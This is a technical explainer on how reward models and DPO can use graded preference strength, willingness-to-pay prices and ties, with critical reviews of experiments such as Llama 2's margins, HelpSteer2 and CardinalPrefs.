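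The new preferences contained information that the ratings did not. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues also converted the old ratings into comparisons by subtracting one from the other. Starting from the regression model, training with the weighted loss produced a score of 92.9 on these converted labels, compared with 93.7 on the preferences that annotators had stated directly.

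NVIDIA kept using the weighted loss for its conventional reward models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the report on a later dataset, cites the earlier comparison as the reason. According to Lambert, though, no way of using preference strength has become standard.

### What a step on the scale is worth

Each of these methods turns words into numbers that someone has to choose. Both of Llama 2's margin tables use equal steps, so moving from "slightly better" to "better" adds as much as moving from "better" to "significantly better". The weighted loss counts one "much better" judgment as much as three "slightly better" judgments, so in the painkiller example, three spelling errors would count as much as an overdose. Regression treats the improvement from a score of 0 to 1 as equal to the improvement from 3 to 4.

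Llama 2's results give some reason to doubt that the steps between ratings are equal. The model trained without a margin ordered 54.5% of pairs correctly at the lowest rating, and 59.8%, 66.9% and 79.1% at the next three. In log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley–Terry model measures gaps, these figures are 0.18, 0.40, 0.70 and 1.33. The steps between them are 0.22, 0.31 and 0.63, so the top step is almost three times the bottom one. Accuracy is a rough measure of these gaps, because it also depends on which differences are easy for the model to learn.

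*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, in which developers assign each grade a probability, such as 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and use these as the targets in RankNet's loss. The implied gaps run from 0.62 to 2.94, and the top step is 2.5 times the bottom one. These steps are closer to Llama 2's pattern than equal steps are, but nobody derived them from the data. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers pick all such numbers by intuition and have to pick again whenever the scale changes.

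Even the right numbers would help only if annotators used the scale in the same way. If two people think equally badly of C but one writes "better" and the other "much better", the loss will reflect a difference of opinion that doesn't exist. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw labels had an agreement score of 0.489, on a measure that penalizes large disagreements most and gives 1 for perfect agreement. Keeping the three closest labels for each pair and discarding the most disputed pairs raised the score to 0.843. It also improved the reward model, which lost a full point on RewardBench when Wang and colleagues put the disputed pairs back. But the agreement score rose largely because this filtering removed disagreements, including any that reflected real differences in values.

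Using graded labels this way also assumes that a label means the same thing on different subjects. An annotator might call one poem significantly better than another because it scans, and call a safe dose significantly better than a poisonous one. Both pairs get a margin of 3. HelpSteer2's guidelines call for "much better" when only one answer is correct and also when there are major differences in readability and formatting, so an annotator who followed them perfectly would give a strength of 3 in both cases. Their worked example of "much better" is a list that should have used lower-case letters as item markers, though the losing answer also got some facts wrong.

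Meta avoided one version of the problem by training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, so "significantly better" did not have to mean the same thing in both sets of ratings. It does seem to have meant different things. The safety model correctly ordered 94.3% of the significantly better safety pairs, while the helpfulness model correctly ordered 80.7% of the significantly better helpfulness pairs. But separate models do not solve the same problem within helpfulness, which covers both poems and medical questions.

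### Offsets in DPO

Like a reward model, DPO can subtract a target margin from its score gap. In DPO, researchers usually call this margin an offset. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a version by Amini and colleagues in which a separate reward model scores both responses. The offset grows with the difference between the two scores, at a rate that someone still has to choose.

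The scale of the offset matters more in DPO because the score includes β. With β at 0.1, reaching a gap of 3 means multiplying the reference policy's odds of B over C by e^30, or about ten trillion. Wang and colleagues tested an offset with β at 0.001, where the same gap would require a factor of e^3000. No realistic training run gets near that, so the gap stays close to zero and the offset acts as a weight. The push is about 0.73 for "slightly better", 0.88 for "better" and 0.95 for "much better", so the strongest preferences get only 1.3 times the push of the weakest.

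Unsurprisingly, the offset changed little. On AlpacaEval 2, Wang and colleagues report length-corrected win rates of 40.4% for plain DPO, 41.1% with the offset and 41.0% with the weighted loss, with standard errors of around 1.7 points. They consider the weighted version the best of the three because it led slightly on another benchmark. Reinforcement learning with their best reward model reached 57.6%, so the choice of training algorithm mattered far more than how DPO used the grade.

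### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues propose asking the judge to compare two preferences instead of using numbers. For the painkiller answers, almost everyone would say that B's advantage over C is greater than A's advantage over B. That places B closer to A than to C, which choice frequencies alone failed to do. It doesn't show exactly how much closer, but comparisons with other pairs can narrow the range. The idea comes from MACBETH, a method that decision analysts use to build numerical scales from judgments about which differences are larger.

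The two preferences can concern different prompts, so a judge might have to decide whether the difference in quality between two poems is greater than the difference in safety between two doses. This is still a hard judgment, but the judge makes it explicitly, whereas a rating scale leaves it implicit in a label used for both preferences.

In training, the gap of the weaker preference becomes the target margin for the stronger one:

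loss = −log σ(gap of the stronger preference − gap of the weaker preference).

The model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference, which would make that preference's gap negative. Chittepu and colleagues prevent this by treating the weaker gap as a fixed number, so that each comparison updates the model only on the stronger pair. They also cap the margin and calculate it from a slowly changing copy of the model, because the first version was unstable.

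Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback. They used the differences between its AI-assigned scores to determine which of two preferences was stronger, then used only that order in training. The "random" version paired preferences at random, while the "iterative" version matched every preference with the same number of weaker ones. The results below are for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The win rate comes from a reward model that compared each method's answers with plain DPO's.

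| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Correlation with score differences | Win rate over plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | – | 11.7% |
| Score difference as offset | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Preference over preference, iterative | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Preference over preference, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

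The random version produced the best answers, even though the offset method used the actual scores. Here the offset also clearly beat the weight on win rate, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found with reward models. The best way to use a grade seems to depend on the model, the data and the test.

The correlations are a rare check on whether a tuned model has learned how much better one response is than another. Giving DPO the exact score differences raised the correlation only from 0.29 to 0.34, so most of the information about preference strength did not generalize to new pairs, whichever method was used.

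The iterative version's 80% accuracy probably has little to do with preference strength, since it rose slightly when Chittepu and colleagues replaced the strength labels with random ones. They suspect that this version benefits from training on more of the weak preferences. The random version trains on fewer of them, because a weak preference seldom wins a comparison and the model learns only from winners. If a spelling pair lost every comparison, for example, it would supply margins for other pairs, but the model would never learn spelling from it.

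In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 judged which preferences were stronger in a sample of 5,000 and agreed with the order of the UltraFeedback scores 75.4% of the time. The random version again had the highest win rate over plain DPO, at 62.2% compared with 56.9% for the offset. Its lead on AlpacaEval 2 was smaller than the uncertainty in the figures, and it had no advantage in accuracy. People took no part in either experiment. Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier research in which comparisons proved more reliable than ratings, but as motivation, not as evidence that annotators would find it easy to judge which of two preferences is stronger.

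### Grades as ordered categories

Ordinal regression is a standard statistical method for data such as "slightly better" and "much better". It assumes that the categories come in a known order and estimates from the data where each one begins. Afsharrad and colleagues apply it to reward models by learning thresholds on the gap between two responses' scores, together with the scores themselves.

Suppose "slightly better" begins at a gap of 0, "better" at 1 and "much better" at 4. A judge perceives the true gap plus random noise and reports the category the result falls in. If the true gap is 2, the probability of "much better" is σ(2 − 4), or 12%. The probability of "better" is σ(2 − 1) − σ(2 − 4), or 61%. The probability of "slightly better" is 15%, and in the remaining 12% of cases the judge prefers the other response. Training chooses the scores and thresholds that make the recorded grades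 most probable.

The thresholds needn't be evenly spaced, so this method doesn't assume equal steps. It also combines choice frequency and stated strength in one model of how people judge. If annotators nearly always call the spelling difference slight and the overdose severe, the model can fit both judgments only by giving the overdose a larger gap.

Afsharrad and colleagues report that their method matches or beats the margin, weight and probability methods on tests of chat, reasoning and safety. Their models predicted the grade of a new pair to within one level about 85% of the time. This is a generous standard, since it accepts "better" when the annotator wrote "much better". Once every pair falls in the right category, spreading the scores and thresholds further apart keeps lowering the loss, much as larger weights would have let Ranking SVM meet any margin. The researchers therefore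 had to add a penalty to keep these values finite. The thresholds are the same for every annotator and prompt, so "much better" requires the same gap in scores for a poem as for advice about a drug dose.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies ordered categories to single responses instead of pairs. Its reward model assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9 for a given response. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from the first response's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's. Training maximises the chance that the response annotators chose beats the one they rejected. If annotators disagree about a response, the model can put some probability on a high rating and some on a low one, whereas an ordinary reward model gives only a single score.

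An optional second stage uses labels that call each response good, normal or bad, and shifts the probability for that response towards ratings of 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3, respectively. These labels give the scores a fixed meaning, which pairwise losses don't provide. For example, two dangerous answers should both get ratings near the bottom of the scale, even if one is better than the other.

With a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the new loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss reduced accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on the benchmarks. The new loss had a much smaller advantage over the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin. On a role-playing test, the margin version scored 64.2 and the ordinal model 64.3, or 67.9 and 68.1 with more training data. Adding the quality labels raised the ordinal model's scores to 65.4 and 70.2. On general benchmarks, the labels helped with questions that have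 a correct answer but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9. The paper attributes this drop to the coarseness of the labels, most of which came from an AI system with light human correction.

The method averages the ratings in the distribution to get a reward, which again assumes equal steps between ratings. Suppose the model rates B at 7 with probability 0.8 and at 3 with probability 0.2, and rates C at 1 with probability 0.6 and at 5 with probability 0.4. B beats C 92% of the time, and their average ratings differ by 3.6. If the model rated C at 4 instead of 5, B would still win 92% of the time, but the averages would differ by 4.0. The recorded choice between B and C can't show which ratings for C are right, yet reinforcement learning would treat them differently.

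## Strength of preference measured in money

Someone using a rating scale has to decide what the step from "better" to "much better" is worth, whereas money already has a unit. If an annotator would pay five dollars for one improvement and one dollar for another, then in the simplest economic theory the first is worth five times as much to them. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, propose training language models on such prices. They argue that comparisons leave out information needed to choose the best model, no matter how many a developer collects.

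### What comparisons leave open

Whitfill and Slocum consider a developer who wants the best model in the feasible set, meaning the models that training can reach. The data record which response the developer prefers in each pair of responses to the same prompt. They prove that no algorithm using only these data can pick the developer's favourite model for every possible preference and every feasible set.

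The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose the first model answers the painkiller question with a safe dose but misspells a word in a cover letter. The second model spells the letter correctly but gives a dangerous dose. One developer runs a health service, and another runs a letter-writing service whose users almost never ask about medicine. Both prefer the safe dose to the dangerous one and the correct letter to the misspelled one, so they give the same answer to every comparison. Yet the health service wants the first model and the letter-writing service wants the second. An algorithm given identical records from both developers has to return the same model to both, so one developer gets the wrong model. Further comparisons wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

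The argument depends on trade-offs between prompts. If one feasible model gave the best response to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to find it. To show that real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the DPO loss on 100 held-out pairs. The average loss fell during training, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those increases may have had other causes, such as overfitting or mistaken labels.

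The theorem also assumes that the developer answers without noise. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that noisy comparisons can contain more information than perfect ones, which give only the order of the options. If errors follow the Bradley–Terry model and the developer can repeat each question indefinitely, the error rates also give the distances between options. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that many noisy comparisons from one person would recover that person's utilities, up to a constant. Whitfill and Slocum reply that datasets usually ask about each pair once, and that how often someone chooses an option is a poor guide to its importance anyway.

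A third condition, that the records in the theorem compare responses only within a prompt, weakens the case for money in particular. Asking each developer "Which matters more to you, the dose or the spelling?" would be enough to tell them apart, and the answer would still be ordinal. The theorem therefore shows that developers need some judgment that spans prompts, and a price is one way to get it.

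### A price as the target

Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators for their willingness to pay: the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. Training then minimises

loss = (score gap − price)².

This is IPO's squared loss with the stated price in place of the constant one half. Developers can use it to train a reward model or apply it to DPO's score, a version that Whitfill and Slocum call cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO). Gao and colleagues had already used the same kind of regression, but they took the differences from a reward model.

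When several people price the same improvement, the best score gap is the average price. Suppose everyone would pay 5 cents to correct the typo in the painkiller answer. Only a fifth of annotators recognise the dangerous dose, and they would pay $20 to avoid it. The others guess, and their prices average out to zero. The average price of the safe dose is then $4, which is 80 times the price of correcting the typo. With the same fifth of annotators informed, the logistic loss instead made the typo count eleven times as much as the overdose. Averaging prices lets the people who see the danger outweigh those who don't, but it also means one careless or extravagant answer can move the result a long way.

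A second theorem states that, with enough data, maximising the average reward learned from prices always selects the developer's favourite feasible model. It rests on several assumptions:

- **The value of a model is a sum over prompts.** This follows from standard axioms of rational choice, mainly the axiom that mixing two models with the same third model doesn't change which of the two is better. It would fail for a developer who withdraws a model after its first dangerous answer, since a second such answer would then do no further damage.
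- **Every dollar has the same value**, however many the annotator has already spent. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear in money. This is reasonable for a few cents. It's less reasonable for an injury, because nobody can offer more than they have.
- **Annotators know and report what an improvement is worth to them**, and the data cover every prompt and every pair of responses.

The prices also need a common scale across prompts, because stretching the scores for one prompt alone can change which model is best. Comparisons do not determine how much each prompt's scores should be stretched.

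### The CardinalPrefs dataset

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments and released them as CardinalPrefs. The conversations came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and from Anthropic's preference data. Five labelers, some undergraduates and some freelancers who had labeled for language models before, ranked the responses and then entered what they would pay for the better one. The labelers said adding a price took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing alone.

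The dataset combines answers given as sums of money with answers from sessions in which the labelers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

Each comparison in the training data has a judgment from only one labeler. On a small separate set, the labelers agreed about 67% of the time. They earned around $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would answer instead of stating their own preference.

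Three checks on the data are less convincing than they appear. The first compares a typical expensive improvement with a typical cheap one. The expensive improvement, priced at 6.34, was from a response containing only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, to a full answer about data structures. A labeler who can price such an obvious difference may still struggle to price a subtle one.

The second check looks at the distribution of prices, which has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve for the scatter of judgments about a single pair, and gaps across different pairs can have any distribution. The shape of the prices therefore doesn't contradict the model, though Whitfill and Slocum count it as evidence against it.

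For the third check, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on prices with CDPO and another on choices with DPO, and measured how well each predicted held-out prices. The squared error was 56% lower for the model trained on prices. It would have been lower even if the prices were only noise, contrary to their reasoning that the errors would then have been similar. A model trained on noise would learn to predict the average price, which keeps squared error low. A model whose gaps are as widely spread as the prices but unrelated to them would have at least twice that error. They scaled the prices to match the spread of Bradley–Terry scores, so most of the 56% reduction could appear even if the model had learned nothing about strength of preference.

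### Majority votes against totals

The first experiment is a small-scale test of the question that the theorem addresses. It uses two models that differ on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which model is better overall. The labelers compared and priced the responses to each prompt, then chose between the models. DPO and CDPO each set only the weight given to one model in a mixture of the two. A method succeeded if it put more weight on the model that the labeler preferred.

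If each model gives one fixed response per prompt, DPO favours the model that wins more prompts, and CDPO favours the model whose wins have the larger total price. The experiment therefore tests whether a labeler's overall choice follows a majority vote or a sum of prices.

CDPO chose the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. These two percentages add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the labeler was indifferent. They imply that the labeler was indifferent in 12 of the 48 cases, preferred CDPO's choice in 32 and preferred DPO's in 4.

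This is the best evidence in the paper that prices contain information that comparisons miss. But participants had just written down prices when they made their overall choices, so the prices may have influenced those choices. Whitfill and Slocum disclose that they piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the difference may be larger than a fresh experiment would find. A majority vote over three prompts was also already right in five cases out of six.

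### A simulated run and a real one

The second experiment used a reward model in place of people to score pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. CDPO was given the exact difference in scores, while DPO was told only which response scored higher. Both methods tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. CDPO's average gain in reward over the untuned model was 50% larger than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. CDPO's advantage came from pairs with medium and large score differences, and the two methods performed about equally on nearly tied pairs.

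Whitfill and Slocum conclude that prices would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only one for every ten rankings. But their simulated prices had no noise, and the model that generated them also graded the results. The conclusion would hold for human prices only if they were nearly as accurate.

The third experiment used the human prices from CardinalPrefs with the same training recipe. The first five rows below give the share of held-out pairs on which each model favoured the response the labeler preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substance or style.

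| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by Claude's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum predicted this pattern. CDPO loses some accuracy on style and gains some on substance, and it does better on expensive pairs than on pairs in general. They report a gain of almost 55% on Arena-Hard. That is correct as a relative gain, but the absolute gain is 2.1 percentage points, and both models lost to GPT-4 at least 94% of the time.

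The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because random guessing would get 50%, and both models scored below that on differences of substance. The stylistic results equal six ninths and five ninths, which suggests the test may have contained very few stylistic pairs. In much of the following table, changing β affects the results more than changing the method.

| β | DPO, all pairs | CDPO, all pairs | DPO, weighted by price | CDPO, weighted by price |
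|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

CDPO never does worse than DPO, which counts in its favour, and its lead at β = 0.01 is large. But a method that trains a model to prefer the better response shouldn't end up at 34%, so something other than the kind of label seems to be affecting these runs. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests barely differed between DPO and CDPO, as Whitfill and Slocum expected from a method that changes a model's priorities rather than its knowledge. As of late 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the experiments.

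### Whose prices

Labelers said what they would pay for a better answer but did not pay it. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between stated and real willingness to pay. If labelers exaggerated every price by the same factor, it would do no harm, because training rescales the prices. Uneven exaggeration would be a problem, for example if a labeler overstated what they would pay for medical safety because a high figure felt responsible, but gave an accurate figure for spelling.

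Wealth causes a different distortion. Two labelers may care equally about an answer and still name different sums, because a dollar matters less to the richer one. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeler's prices by their standard deviation, which stops a labeler who names large sums from dominating. This works if all the labelers see a similar mix of prompts. If one labeler received the medical questions and another the cover letters, the division would give overdoses and typos about the same weight.

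Five labelers are also too few to represent the public, which Whitfill and Slocum don't try to do. Their theorem is about one developer's preference, and the labelers' prices stand in for it. For a population, Gölz and colleagues show that if users have different utilities and each gives a single noisy comparison, no method is guaranteed to produce the model with the highest average utility. This is true even if there are unlimited users and each one's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model.

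### Why researchers chose comparisons

Developers originally collected comparisons because people seemed to give them more reliably than numerical scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues give this as their main reason in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They found it much easier for people to be consistent when comparing clips of a simulated robot than when scoring them.

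That was a report of their experience. The paper's experiment used simulated feedback, so it tested how well a network learns from each kind of label, not how well people provide them. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of the rewards varied a lot. On Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 100 participants each, and randomly assigned each participant to give numbers or to compare items in pairs. They turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. For five tasks, they measured error as the share of pairs in the wrong order. The other two tasks, on taglines and search results, have no correct answers, so they measured error as the share of judgments on which people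 disagreed.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating the areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
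| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

In every task, people compared items faster and more accurately than they scored them. If they compared items by silently scoring each one, the error rates for comparing and scoring should have been about the same. Shah and colleagues infer that comparing is a different mental process from scoring.

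The paper's analysis favours comparisons only when the noise in each comparison is low enough. A number contains more information than a choice between two items, and enough of that information may remain despite the noise to make numbers the better format. The paper recommends testing both formats on a few questions with known answers.

Willingness to pay avoids part of the problem because the labeler sees both responses and picks one before naming a price, so a developer who distrusts the prices can discard them and keep the choices. It also reportedly takes only 6–10% more time, while the scoring tasks above took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long as comparing. But those tasks asked for a number for each item, so we can't infer from them how reliably people put a number on the difference between two items.

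The format of a question can also change the answer. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single responses and separate comparisons of the same responses. For human annotators, the two disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. Because "equal" was a possible answer, that figure includes cases where annotators rated two responses equally and then chose one, as well as cases where they reversed their preference. In some cases, annotators gave higher ratings to responses packed with information but chose the more accurate response when they saw the two together.

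Bansal and colleagues then used reward models trained on each format to select the best of several responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively, so in both cases the model trained on the format used for judging gained more. A test that weights pairs by their prices might favour a model trained on prices for the same reason.

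### Strength without prices

Gambles can measure strength of preference without money. Suppose an annotator can choose either the misspelled painkiller answer for certain or a gamble that gives the clean answer with probability p and the dangerous one otherwise. If the annotator is indifferent when p is 99%, they value the improvement from dangerous to misspelled 99 times as much as the improvement from misspelled to clean. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between lotteries determine a person's values up to a shift and a change of scale.

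The gamble has to involve more than one prompt to avoid the insufficiency theorem. The two developers in the proof could agree on every gamble about the dose and every gamble about the letter, and still disagree about which prompt matters more. A useful question would be whether annotators prefer a guaranteed correction to the letter or a 1% chance of correcting the dose. Whitfill and Slocum list lottery choices as a direction for future research. Annotators would need to reason carefully about small probabilities, which people tend to do badly.

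Chittepu and colleagues propose asking which of two preferences is stronger, a question that involves neither money nor probabilities. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, a complete ranking of the differences between values determines those values up to a linear transformation. Developers who already have graded labels can instead learn the value of each grade from the data, as Afsharrad and colleagues do.

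Asking each person more than one question helps when studying populations. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes research showing that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one with strong preferences. Two comparisons per person can, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. The survey also reports that asking people to pick the best of three options gives almost complete information.

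Response times would cost nothing to collect. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) draws on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence and decides once it reaches a threshold. Evidence accumulates faster when the options differ more in value, so quick choices tend to indicate strong preferences. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the same relationship to estimate people's values from both their choices and their response times.

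Some people are slower than others, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare response times only within groups, such as the choices of one annotator. Their method sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps. It uses the Plackett–Luce formula, with comparisons in place of responses and a fixed gap of zero at the bottom of the list. With one comparison per group, this reduces to the ordinary pairwise logistic loss. On artificial data with simulated response times, the method matched the ordinary loss with 61% to 83% as much data.

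Kaufmann and colleagues tested several signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with judgments from 227 crowdworkers and four annotations per pair. Reward models trained with real response times performed poorly, perhaps because the recorded times included filling in explanations and other ratings. Using labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points.

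Agreement is another form of choice frequency, so its success here doesn't solve the problem that led Whitfill and Slocum to measure preferences in money. Response times have the same weakness, because they depend on how easy a difference is to see. Annotators would probably spot the typo within seconds and take longer to notice the dangerous dose, so their response times would make the preference about the typo look stronger.

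## Ties in DPO training and in Chatbot Arena

A labeler who has to pick the better of two answers can't report a tie unless the developer offers that option, whereas a labeler who puts a price on an improvement can write zero. The pairwise logistic loss has no term for ties, so developers who collect them have to convert or discard them before training.

### Dropping, splitting or forcing

Suppose 100 annotators compare A, the correctly spelled painkiller answer, with B, the misspelled one. Thirty prefer A, ten prefer B (perhaps by mistake), and sixty call it a tie because both give the right dose.

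The simplest treatment is to drop the ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes Meta's report on Llama 3 as an example. Meta's rule for DPO was to keep pairs in which annotators rated one response "better" or "significantly better" and "discard samples with similar responses". Qwen2's developers reached a similar result by having a reward model pick the best and the worst of several samples. Dropping the 60 ties leaves 30 votes against 10, which implies a score gap of log 3, or 1.10.

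The second treatment counts a tie as half a win for each side. Answer A then has 60 wins and B has 40, so the gap shrinks to 0.41. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes this treatment as the method behind Chatbot Arena's rankings.

Developers can also force annotators to name a winner. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that if people pick at random whenever they see a tie, the logistic loss learns the same gap as it would from half-wins. But people may not pick at random. The misspelled word is the only difference between A and B, so all sixty who saw a tie might choose A. The split would then be 90–10 and the gap 2.20, more than five times the gap from half-wins.

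Datasets sometimes record a preference that no annotator expressed. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a popular version of UltraFeedback. GPT-4 scored two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois 8.5 each, but the dataset lists one as preferred. Even when the model being trained scores two such answers equally, DPO pushes it towards the recorded winner with half the maximum strength.

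The choice between dropping ties and splitting them doesn't always matter. *RENEW* (2026) compares the two for world models, networks that predict what will happen next in an environment such as a puzzle game. The differences were small and didn't consistently favour either. A tie there meant that two predictions had exactly the same error, so no human judgment was involved.

### Rao and Kupper's threshold

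Statisticians proposed two models with a separate outcome for ties long before language models were tuned. Both extend the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge in effect perceives A's true score minus B's, plus logistic noise, and picks A if the result is above zero.

In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper argued that a judge may be unable to perceive a small difference. They added a threshold α. The judge picks A only if the perceived gap is above α, picks B only if it is below −α, and otherwise declares a tie. The probabilities follow directly:

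P(A wins) = σ(gap − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−gap − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins).

With ν = exp(α), the last line simplifies to (ν² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins). Setting α to zero removes ties and restores the Bradley–Terry model. The first line is also the formula inside Llama 2's margin loss, with α as the target margin. In Rao and Kupper's model, however, α represents the smallest difference a judge can perceive.

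The painkiller votes determine both the gap and α. Because 30% chose A, gap − α equals log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, and because 10% chose B, −gap − α equals log(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. Subtracting the second equation from the first and halving the result gives a gap of 0.67, so α is 1.52.

### Davidson's geometric mean

In this solution A wins three times as often as B, yet the ratio of their Bradley–Terry strengths is only 1.96. Roger Davidson objected to that kind of mismatch in 1970. He wanted to keep a rule from Duncan Luce's theory of choice, under which the ratio of wins equals the ratio of strengths:

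P(A wins) / P(B wins) = exp(gap).

He then required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product:

P(tie) = 2ν × √(P(A wins) × P(B wins)).

Since the three probabilities add up to one, these two requirements determine all of them:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap) + 2ν × exp(−gap/2)).

For the painkiller pair, the first requirement gives a gap of log(30/10), or 1.10. The second gives ν = 0.6 / (2 × √0.03), or 1.73. Davidson's model therefore gives the same gap as dropping the ties, as long as the developer considers one pair alone and estimates ν from the data.

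In both models, ties are most common when the scores are equal, and they become rarer at different rates as the gap between the scores grows. Suppose developers set the constants so that responses with equal scores tie half the time. At a gap of 4.60, where the Bradley–Terry model gives the better response a 99% chance of winning, Rao and Kupper's model predicts a tie in about 3% of judgments and Davidson's in about 17%.

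### A tie option and the dangerous dose

A tie option could reduce the imbalance that choice frequencies create between typos and overdoses. Suppose 100 annotators compare B with C, the dangerous answer, and only the 20 who recognise the danger all choose B. Of the other 80, 79 say they can't tell and call it a tie, and one picks C. The table gives the best gap for each pair considered alone. In the forced-choice row, the 60 annotators who saw a tie between A and B all choose A because of the typo, while the 79 who couldn't judge the doses guess at random.

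| Treatment of ties | A over B (spelling) | B over C (dose) |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 2.20 | 0.38 |
| Half a win each way | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Dropped | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| Rao–Kupper, α estimated for each pair | 0.67 | 1.60 |
| Davidson, ν estimated for each pair | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν fixed at 3 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Davidson, ν fixed at 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

When annotators must choose, the typo counts almost six times as much as the overdose. When they can abstain and the developer drops the abstentions, the overdose counts 2.7 times as much as the typo, because the few annotators with an opinion about the dose nearly all agree. This reversal requires uninformed annotators to know that they are uninformed.

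The last two rows lose the advantage because, with a fixed constant, either model can fit a high rate of ties only by moving the two scores closer together. It therefore treats 79 ties that meant "I don't know" as evidence that a safe dose and a dangerous one are nearly equal.

### Adding ties to DPO

Both models use only the difference between two scores, so DPO's score fits into them without changes. Chen and colleagues built a version of DPO on each, fixing ν at 3 for Rao and Kupper's model and 1 for Davidson's. In both versions, a pair recorded as a win pushes the scores apart, much as in ordinary DPO. A tied pair pushes the scores together and has no effect once they are equal.

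For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 English versions of each source sentence. BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored each version against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The Chinese–English task had about 16,000 pairs of each kind, and the French–English task about 800. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers first trained an ordinary DPO model and then, for each post, labeled the pair with the smallest score gap as a tie.

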